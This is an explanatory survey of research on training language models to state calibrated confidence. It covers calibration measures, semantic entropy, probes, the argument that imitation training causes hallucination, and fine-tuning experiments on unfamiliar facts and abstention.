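# Training language models to represent their own uncertainty

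## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering questions. They answer many questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually sound just as confident, so readers often cannot tell which are which. Researchers want a model to report how likely each answer is to be right. It should write "80% sure" on the kind of question it gets right about 80% of the time, and indicate when it has no basis for an answer. A probability or hedge that the model writes out is its stated confidence. Training a language model to represent its own uncertainty mostly means training it so that readers can rely on its stated confidence.

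### How developers train a model

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The model returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It might pick "David". The program then adds "David" to the text and runs the model again, this time perhaps getting "Fincher". Because the picks are random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

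The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, and at each position an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to that token. It is close to zero if $p$ was near 1 and very large if $p$ was near 0. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

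Next, developers collect a much smaller set of prompts with good responses and continue the same next-token training on those. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation training in which the model learns to reproduce text that a person or another model has written. It mostly shapes how the model responds and adds little new ability.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that of the three stages, only this one optimizes the model over its own outputs. This matters a good deal for uncertainty, because a model's mistakes can show up only where it has answered something.

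### The probability of a sentence and the probability of a claim

A language model assigns a probability to every token. These are probabilities of strings of words, which differ from the probability that an answer is true. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014, but this doesn't mean the answer is almost certainly false.

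Paraphrase causes a second problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). No single string gets more than half the probability, yet the model gives the same answer nine times in ten. Their remedy is to group the strings by meaning and add up each group:

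$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is a string and $c$ is the set of strings that share a meaning. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase an answer is feasible for the capital of France. It is much less feasible for a complicated claim, whose paraphrases are too many to list and hard to tell from near misses, as Lin, Hilton and Evans noted in 2022 when they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. The sum also doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. The 0.9 in the example is the probability that the model will say Paris. Only a comparison with the facts can show whether answers that a model gives nine times in ten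 are right nine times in ten.

### Ignorance and the variety of good continuations

A low token probability can also reflect either uncertainty about a fact or the availability of several acceptable words. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland". Suppose the model put only 5% on "Finland". The lake is in Sweden, so the low probability was a useful sign of a possible error. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5% on "lakes", the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and "people". Those alternatives don't make it any less likely that Sweden has beautiful lakes.

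The first case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The second, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, comes from there being several acceptable ways to go on. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes the split as an equation, which holds for a model whose next-token probabilities match the true frequencies:

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(q_X) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

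Here $X$ is the preceding text, $Y$ is the next token, and $q_X$ is the model's prediction. The left side is the average entropy of the predictions. The term $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that even a perfect predictor would have, and $I(Y; X \mid q_X)$ is the information about the next token in the text that the model failed to extract. Further training can reduce only this last term.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model's internals distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to unpredictable text. They counted a small model's uncertainty about a token as ignorance if a larger model predicted that token with near certainty. Then they trained a probe to pick out those tokens. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. The probe was almost perfect on Wikipedia articles, and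 without further training it also did well on program code and foreign-language text. It could not have relied only on entropy, a measure of how spread out the small model's prediction was, because the researchers restricted the test to tokens with nearly the same entropy. However, the large model is only a stand-in for the truth, so tokens that depend on facts neither model has learned can get the wrong label. The classifiers also missed too many cases on realistic, unbalanced text to be practical.

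### Measuring confidence against results

Checking a model's confidence requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) sets out the standard measures. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between mean confidence and the fraction right in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

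Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average over the ten answers is 0.33.

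If the model had assigned 60% confidence to every answer, the calibration gap would disappear and the Brier score would fall to 0.24, but a reader still couldn't tell which six answers to trust. The confidence figures would lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

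| Stated confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 20% on the four wrong | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last row shows why ECE alone can mislead. This model is by far the most useful of the three, but its ECE is worse than that of the model that assigns 60% to everything. AUROC, in contrast, does not detect miscalibration. It depends only on the ranking, so adding ten points to every stated probability would not change it. The Brier score penalizes both poor ranking and miscalibration. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

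Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

### Three meanings of "what the model knows"

A model's knowledge state is which questions it can and cannot answer correctly at a given point in its training. Researchers measure it in at least three ways.

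The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty about a question is its chance of answering correctly. We can estimate this by asking the question many times and taking the fraction of answers that are correct, which requires a reference answer to grade them against.

Answer spread measures only how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials counts as about 95% confident in that answer. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

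The third measure is what a probe can decode from the activations. To make this precise, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible but incorrect one, and defines knowledge of the question as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, so the definition covers both knowledge that is expressed in the outputs and knowledge that can be decoded only from the activations.

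These measures can disagree badly. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero spread and no chance of being right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's most likely answer was wrong and fifteen further samples all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but on science questions the number of perfectly consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these consistent errors, about chance or worse. This is partly because the errors were selected for having no spread, which is what semantic entropy measures. More tellingly, probes also did worse on consistent errors. Tested on the dataset they were trained on, they scored 0.75 to 0.86, against 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors.

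Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning mode on and off and the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on the mathematics set MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so agreement among samples is still generally a good sign that an answer is correct, but it is a poor guide on the hard problems that remain.

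A model's activations can also contain knowledge that its outputs don't show. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. By their definition of knowledge, a probe on the activations found on average 40% more than the best score based on output probabilities, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries, so the model would appear not to know these answers if judged by its chance of being right.

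How deeply such knowledge is hidden is open to dispute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, while a probe trained on other argument structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the gap between the model's own output scores for YES and NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. Every gap fell on the YES side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They also found that when a model writes free-form answers, ten surface features of the text matched or beat probes. Some of what looks like inner knowledge in such studies may therefore be detectable from the answer itself.

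On ordinary questions the differences are smaller. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors of correctness for three models. On trivia questions, predictors that used only the spread of meanings reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88. Adding token probabilities and activations raised it to about 0.91 for one model and 0.90 for the other two.

Training methods target different ones of these quantities. Some teach a model its rate of correct answers, some teach it the spread of its answers, and some reward it according to a probe's reading. The choice matters because a model that faithfully reports the spread of its answers will state high confidence in a wrong answer if it gives that answer every time.

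### The puzzle

Training text reflects what its writers knew, but a model trained on it will know different things and have different weaknesses. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at sums like 2 × 3 × 7, so human uncertainty would have been a bad guide to its errors on either task. When someone in the training text writes "I'm not sure", they are describing their own doubt. The model's answers did not exist when those documents were written, and which answers are right changes during training. The model therefore can't learn from the documents which of its own answers to doubt, and needs another source of that information to state its confidence accurately.

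## The argument that imitating text cannot teach a model its own limits

If no document records what a particular model knows, a model trained to reproduce documents should express doubt in the wrong places. Researchers were making this argument by 2021, and later experimenters cite two statements of it from April 2023. The first is *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023), a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked there on training models from human feedback. He argued that imitation training is not enough to prevent hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce, and that reinforcement learning can help. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg then set out the reasoning at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), concluding that imitation "teaches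 the model to lie".

### From the training penalty to misplaced confidence

The argument rests on four premises.

1. Imitation training rewards a model for reproducing what a writer wrote, including the writer's expressions of confidence and doubt.
2. Those expressions depended on what the writer knew.
3. The model lacks some of the writer's knowledge and has some knowledge that the writer lacked.
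4. The text does not show where the two differ.

It follows that the model learns to sound sure where the writer would have been sure, whether or not it knows the answer itself.

The penalty $-\log p$ makes a model match the writer's rate of doubt. Suppose writers answer 90% of questions of some kind and write "I don't know" to the other 10%, and the model can't predict which questions will stump them. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability $p$, its average penalty for that choice is

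$$-0.1 \log p - 0.9 \log(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when $p$ is 0.1. A model that can answer only 60% of these questions would have to give "I don't know" a probability of 40% to reflect its own ignorance. That would raise the penalty to 0.55, and training would push the probability back toward 10%. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, but it scores the model's prediction of what the writer wrote, regardless of whether the model could have answered.

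A second formula shows what a perfect imitator does when the writer knew something that it doesn't:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the writer's next words, $h$ is the information that only the writer had, and $P(h)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible value of $h$. Suppose a biographer has looked up a woman's year of birth in a parish register. The model has only the rest of the page, and gives probability 0.5 to 1851, 0.3 to 1852 and 0.2 to 1853. The biographer simply writes the year found in the register, such as "born in 1851". A model that imitates such writers therefore writes one of the three years, with those probabilities, and with no more hedging than the biographer would use. A program that drew a year at random from the model's probabilities and then wrote as if it had read that year in the register would produce the same distribution of text.

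No biographer who had seen the register would write "probably about 1852", so $P(x \mid h)$ for that phrase is zero for every $h$. The sum is therefore zero too, and the model never writes the phrase. Its doubt would show up as different answers if someone asked it the same question many times, but a reader normally sees only one answer.

Developers could in principle remove the problem by putting everything the writer knew into the text before the answer. But they can't list it all, and they get no warning when they leave something out. The model then fills the gap with a guess in the same tone as everything else.

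The writer and the model can also differ in skill, even when they have the same information. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates them will rarely use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic. If the model is better at arithmetic than the person it imitates, it will waste time using a calculator when it doesn't need one. That is usually less dangerous, but it can lead people to underestimate the model.

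### An example with 100 questions

How much this matters depends on how much the writer's knowledge overlaps with the model's. For example, the writer might be able to answer 90 of 100 questions and the model 60, with 55 that both can answer.

| | Writer knows | Writer doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Model doesn't know | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

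The writer answers 90 of 100 questions, all correctly, and writes "I don't know" to the other ten. A perfect imitator answers the same 90 and writes "I don't know" to the same ten. But it knows the answers to only 55 of the 90 and guesses confidently at the other 35. It also could have answered five of the ten questions to which it writes "I don't know". If a tenth of its guesses are right, 58.5 of its 90 confident answers are correct, or 65%.

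This imitator can predict which ten questions would have stumped the writer. If it had learned only that the writer gives up on one question in ten, and gave up at random at the same rate, it would answer 54 of the 60 questions it can answer correctly and guess at 36 others, and 64% of its confident answers would be correct. Predicting the writer's ignorance perfectly raises that figure by only about one percentage point, because the questions the writer can't answer have so little to do with the ones the model can't. If the writer had known all 100 answers, the model would have learned never to write "I don't know".

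### Fine-tuning on answers the model doesn't have

Schulman applied the argument to supervised fine-tuning. According to a report of the talk in The Decoder, he described the model's knowledge as a graph of facts learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that looks up facts in this graph and puts them into words. Training on "Sci-Fi" as the answer to a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to state a fact already in the graph. But if the graph doesn't contain the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. The people who write the answers usually can't avoid this because they don't know what is in the graph.

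Goldberg confines the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the writer and the model have the same information. When a user asks for a story, there is no fact to get wrong. For questions that do rely on memory, imitation helps if the model already has the answer, because it strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. If the model doesn't have the answer, it may memorize the one it is given, which is harmless but of little use for other questions, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. One reader of the note asked how training on true answers could teach a model to lie. It can because a model trained to answer "*Solo*" may learn to answer other questions whether or not it has the facts, and those answers may be false.

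In reinforcement learning, invented answers mostly score badly, so Goldberg expects the model to end up relying on what it knows or abstaining.

Both men saw the same defect in copying another model's answers. In 2023 developers were fine-tuning freely available base models on the output of OpenAI's GPT models, as in the Alpaca project. Here the GPT model takes the place of the writer in the table above. The smaller model learns to answer wherever the GPT model had an answer, and Schulman predicted that it would hallucinate more as a result. Goldberg added that the smaller model may also learn to abstain from questions it could answer, because the GPT model could not.

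### Treating its own guesses as evidence

Pretraining may push models toward overconfidence in another way. Documents are full of facts that the model has not yet stored, and it predicts the rest of a document better if it treats them as true. When an article gives an unfamiliar bridge's opening date as 1883, a good predictor assigns more probability to mentions of ironwork and horse-drawn traffic in the next few sentences. When the model writes such an article, "1883" is only a guess, but the network processes it as it would a date from a reliable author and bases the rest of the article on it. Fine-tuning may make this worse by steering the model toward writing like that of experts, who seldom write that their last sentence was wrong.

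Models that reason at length before answering are a partial counterexample. In one example OpenAI published, its o1 model began a sentence that needed the degree of a mathematical expression, stopped, and worked out the degree first. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example isn't evidence that imitation alone teaches a model to recognize when it lacks information.

### What models do with unfamiliar questions

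The argument implies that a model's behavior on questions beyond its knowledge depends on how its fine-tuning data treated such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this. A model struggles to learn the right answer to each question that its pretraining left it unprepared for. It can still reduce its total penalty by making one "blind guess" for all of them, using whatever distribution of responses does best on average:

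$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target or reward, and $L$ is the penalty. The guess $P(y)$ does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

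The experiments mainly used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One set used MMLU, an exam with four options per question, A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.70, and the fine-tuning data had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In one version of the data, the target letters were spread evenly across A to D. In another, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those for familiar questions stayed even. Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second's moved toward 50% B and 50% C.

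For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, the researchers asked the pretrained model each question twelve times and counted the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the same questions with three different sets of targets.

| Fine-tuning targets | Behavior as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
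| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No change in how often it writes "I don't know" |

The random placement is a control showing that seeing many examples of abstaining isn't enough to teach a model when to abstain. Both datasets with "I don't know" targets contained the same number of them, but the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions only when the researchers had decided where to put the targets by testing what it knew.

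Models trained with reinforcement learning showed the same fallback. They guessed at unfamiliar questions when the reward penalized abstaining as much as a wrong answer, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. So reinforcement learning stops models from guessing only if the reward favors abstaining over a wrong answer.

A reward model, the network that often does the scoring in reinforcement learning, can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues built two reward models on Llama 2, training one on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on Llama 2's own. Some of GPT-3.5's answers had high scores for facts that Llama 2 didn't know, and the reward model trained on them greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. The other reward model did not, because Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores. The researchers then used each reward model to train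 a model to write biographies and plot summaries. The two models produced about as many true statements, but the one trained with the second reward model produced far fewer false ones.

These results are good evidence that models fall back on a learned default, but they come from small models fine-tuned for one task at a time. The hypothesis is also less informative about questions on which a model has partial knowledge.

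### A habit of guessing, or forgetting?

Training on unknown facts might also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, prompted Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times per question and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

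The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and their presence had made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training. A model that they trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of test questions right at the early stopping point and 25.8% after it had memorized its training data. On the facts PaLM had known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A straight line fitted the results across mixtures well:

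$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is in percent, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts the model has learned. Each unknown fact it learned therefore lowered accuracy about as much as each known one raised it. Learning unknown answers to questions such as where a place is located also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without drawing on what it knew, as the argument predicts.

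More recent experiments suggest that forgetting is the cause instead. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do similar harm. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real questions the model could previously answer fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale, although the model learned those facts just as completely.

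The researchers then made names that were partly random. With 10,000 new facts, the drop was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the partly random names, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones. The more the network's activations for a new name resembled those for real cities, the more harm the new facts did. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere mainly with similar facts already stored, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model forget that Milan is in Italy.

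This weakens the 2024 results as evidence for a habit of guessing, but it mostly doesn't affect the main argument. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning. Schulman and Goldberg were mostly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and Kang and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence about those. A habit of guessing might also be limited to strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee", which look nothing like the names in ordinary questions.

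### Objections from readers of Goldberg's note

Comments under Goldberg's note raise two substantial objections. One is that fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge. Schulman pictures a fixed graph of facts with a small function on top. If training adjusts all the network's parameters, it can add *Solo* to the graph, and the model then answers from knowledge. On this view, full fine-tuning is just more pretraining, which supposedly doesn't teach models to make things up.

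The commenter was right that fine-tuning can add facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated all the parameters of a small model, it learned 94.6% of 8,000 facts it hadn't known. But its accuracy on separate facts it had already known ended at 78.0%, compared with 95.8% when they trained it on known facts only. More importantly, having learned *Solo* doesn't help a model with the next unfamiliar film, and it still has to write something when asked about that one. The same problem arises in pretraining, since the formula for the imitator applies to any text, and a pretrained model will give an unfamiliar birth year as flatly as a biographer would. The direct experimental evidence is incomplete here, because Kang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network fixed.

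The other objection is based on results in a 2022 OpenAI paper that Schulman co-wrote about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In one figure, the supervised fine-tuned model hallucinated less than the base model, and the versions trained further with reinforcement learning hallucinated more than the supervised one. This seems to be the opposite of what Schulman's argument predicts. Another commenter replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes, and that the supervised model's advantage over the reinforcement learning versions was small and held only for the largest model.

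A better reply is that the InstructGPT team counted hallucinations on tasks where the answer should come entirely from a text in the prompt, such as summarizing. Goldberg's argument explicitly excludes those tasks, because the writer and the model have the same information. So the figure doesn't count against the argument, but it does show that "supervised fine-tuning causes hallucinations" is too broad a claim.

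### A strong and a weak conclusion

Some people draw the strong conclusion that imitation training can never teach a model where its knowledge ends, because text can never supply the missing signal. Others draw a weaker conclusion, that the labels must depend on the model, so someone has to test what this particular model can answer and base the training text on the results.

Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment is enough to reject the strong conclusion. Through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on written targets, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions it had not seen in training. In the example with 100 questions, developers would write "I don't know" as the target for the 40 that the model can't answer. The penalty would then push the model toward its own 40% instead of the writer's 10%. Premise 4 no longer holds, because the text now shows what the model lacks.

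Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on true answers throughout answered every question and got 43.0% right. The more cautious model was clearly more reliable when it answered, but it gave about 36 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 43, so it must have abstained on some that it would have got right.

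Goldberg's own conclusion is closer to the weak one than it first appears. He writes that "we must use RL", but he counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. His case against imitation is also partly practical, because developers don't know what the model knows. They can find out by asking it, but this takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in total, to sort their dataset. The resulting labels also go out of date as further training changes what the model can answer.

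Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) still defend the strong conclusion. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, they write that a language model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". They count poor calibration among the failures that training cannot fix, and hold that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example by adjusting its probabilities on separate test data. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and the paper proposes a different class of model for fields such as insurance and medicine.

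Their formal result concerns information that a written description leaves out. If a description leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about a quantity with $m$ possible values, any model that works only from the description gets the quantity wrong with a probability of at least

$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

With 1,025 possible values and six bits of uncertainty, the error rate is at least 50%, however large the model. The same reasoning explains why a model can't learn its own success rate from documents by other people. But the limit depends on the training data, and developers can add the model's own graded answers to that data. Vandeventer and colleagues' remark about confidence is fair for the models they describe, whose training data contains no such answers.

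Schulman himself was always less pessimistic. In an earlier interview on the podcast Talk RL, he said that getting models to know what they know "isn't actually that hard", though there were practical difficulties. He reasoned that a language model must have the information it needs to judge whole answers because its probabilities for the next token are already well calibrated. According to The Decoder, he said in the Berkeley talk that imitating fine-tuning examples can teach a model how to express doubt, admit an error or challenge a premise, and that reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg gives a practical reason for that order, which is that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if it never does.

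## What predicting text already teaches a model about its uncertainty

Schulman had reason to be optimistic because pretraining tests what a model knows. A model that assigns too much probability to the wrong tokens gets a high penalty, so its own errors shape its training even though no document describes them.

### Why log loss leads to calibration

Researchers call the penalty $-\log p$ log loss. Suppose a model meets many questions with two possible answers each. The answer it favors is right in a fraction $q$ of them, and it can't tell which ones. If it gives the favored answer a probability $p$ every time, its average penalty is

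$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the slope of this penalty as $p$ changes is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope of the average penalty is positive when the model is overconfident ($p > q$), so training lowers $p$. It is negative when the model is underconfident, so training raises $p$, and it is zero only when $p = q$. When $q$ is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.696 at 70% confidence and 0.673 at 60%. The difference is small, but training repeats the correction over an enormous amount of text.

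Models differ in which questions they can tell apart. A model that has stored half of the answers can give those a probability near 1 and assign lower probabilities only on the remaining questions, while a model that has stored none has to treat all the questions alike. Two models trained on the same text can therefore assign different probabilities, each suited to what that model has learned.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a version of this argument for whole strings of text. Take the set $A$ of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Starting from $s = 1$, the average loss $L$ changes at the rate

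$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

Here $\hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model writes a string in $A$, and $p(A)$ is the share of real text that falls in $A$. If the two differ, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to learn this rescaling should therefore end up with the two nearly equal. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that had learned nothing and gave every string the same probability would also satisfy it.

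Base models tend to be calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was also calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't use log loss, so it doesn't correct inaccurate probabilities unless the developers design the reward to do so.

### Calibration over meanings

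The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, but for open questions, good token probabilities don't guarantee the right probabilities for the meanings of possible answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether base models are also calibrated over meanings, and why they would be.

Suppose a model gives its most common answer, in various wordings, 70% of the time on some group of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Training could lower the loss by taking a little probability away from every wording of the common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture, with proofs of weaker statements, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy if the network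 can compute, before generating the first token, how its probability divides among the possible answers. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the model can't predict its answer without doing the calculation.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on base models and their chat versions, ranging from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each trivia, factual or mathematics question, they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Many chat versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which also uses log loss, but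 became much worse after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, which doesn't use log loss.

Step-by-step reasoning also left the base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. On school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so the spread of answers made the models look less reliable than they were.

This is the strongest evidence that pretraining gives a model usable information about its own limits. No one gave these models information about which trivia they had stored, yet the agreement among their answers matched their success rate. But the match is an average over many questions, so a model can still give the same wrong answer to a question every time, as Tan and colleagues found. If a model always repeats its answer to each of 1,000 questions and gets 990 of them right, it is close to calibrated, but the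 agreement among its answers doesn't show which ten are wrong.

### Why a calibrated model must make errors

The previous section's model, which imitates biographers, has calibrated probabilities but still writes false birth years. Kalai and colleagues show that this problem is general, even when the training text contains no errors.

They compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now build a test in which half the items come from the error-free training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a string if it gives the string a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges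 ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability that the model writes an error is at least

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap $|\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, with $A$ as the set of accepted strings.

Suppose a calibrated model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 20% of the valid text. Each error it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of these errors at least 10% of the time. Because it is calibrated, it must also put about 20% of its probability on strings that it rejects. There are few valid strings, and each rejected one gets at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all of that 20% goes to errors. In total, the model writes errors at least about 30% of the time. This is twice its misjudgment rate on the half-and-half test, which is 15%, the average of 10% and 20%. That explains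 the factor of 2.

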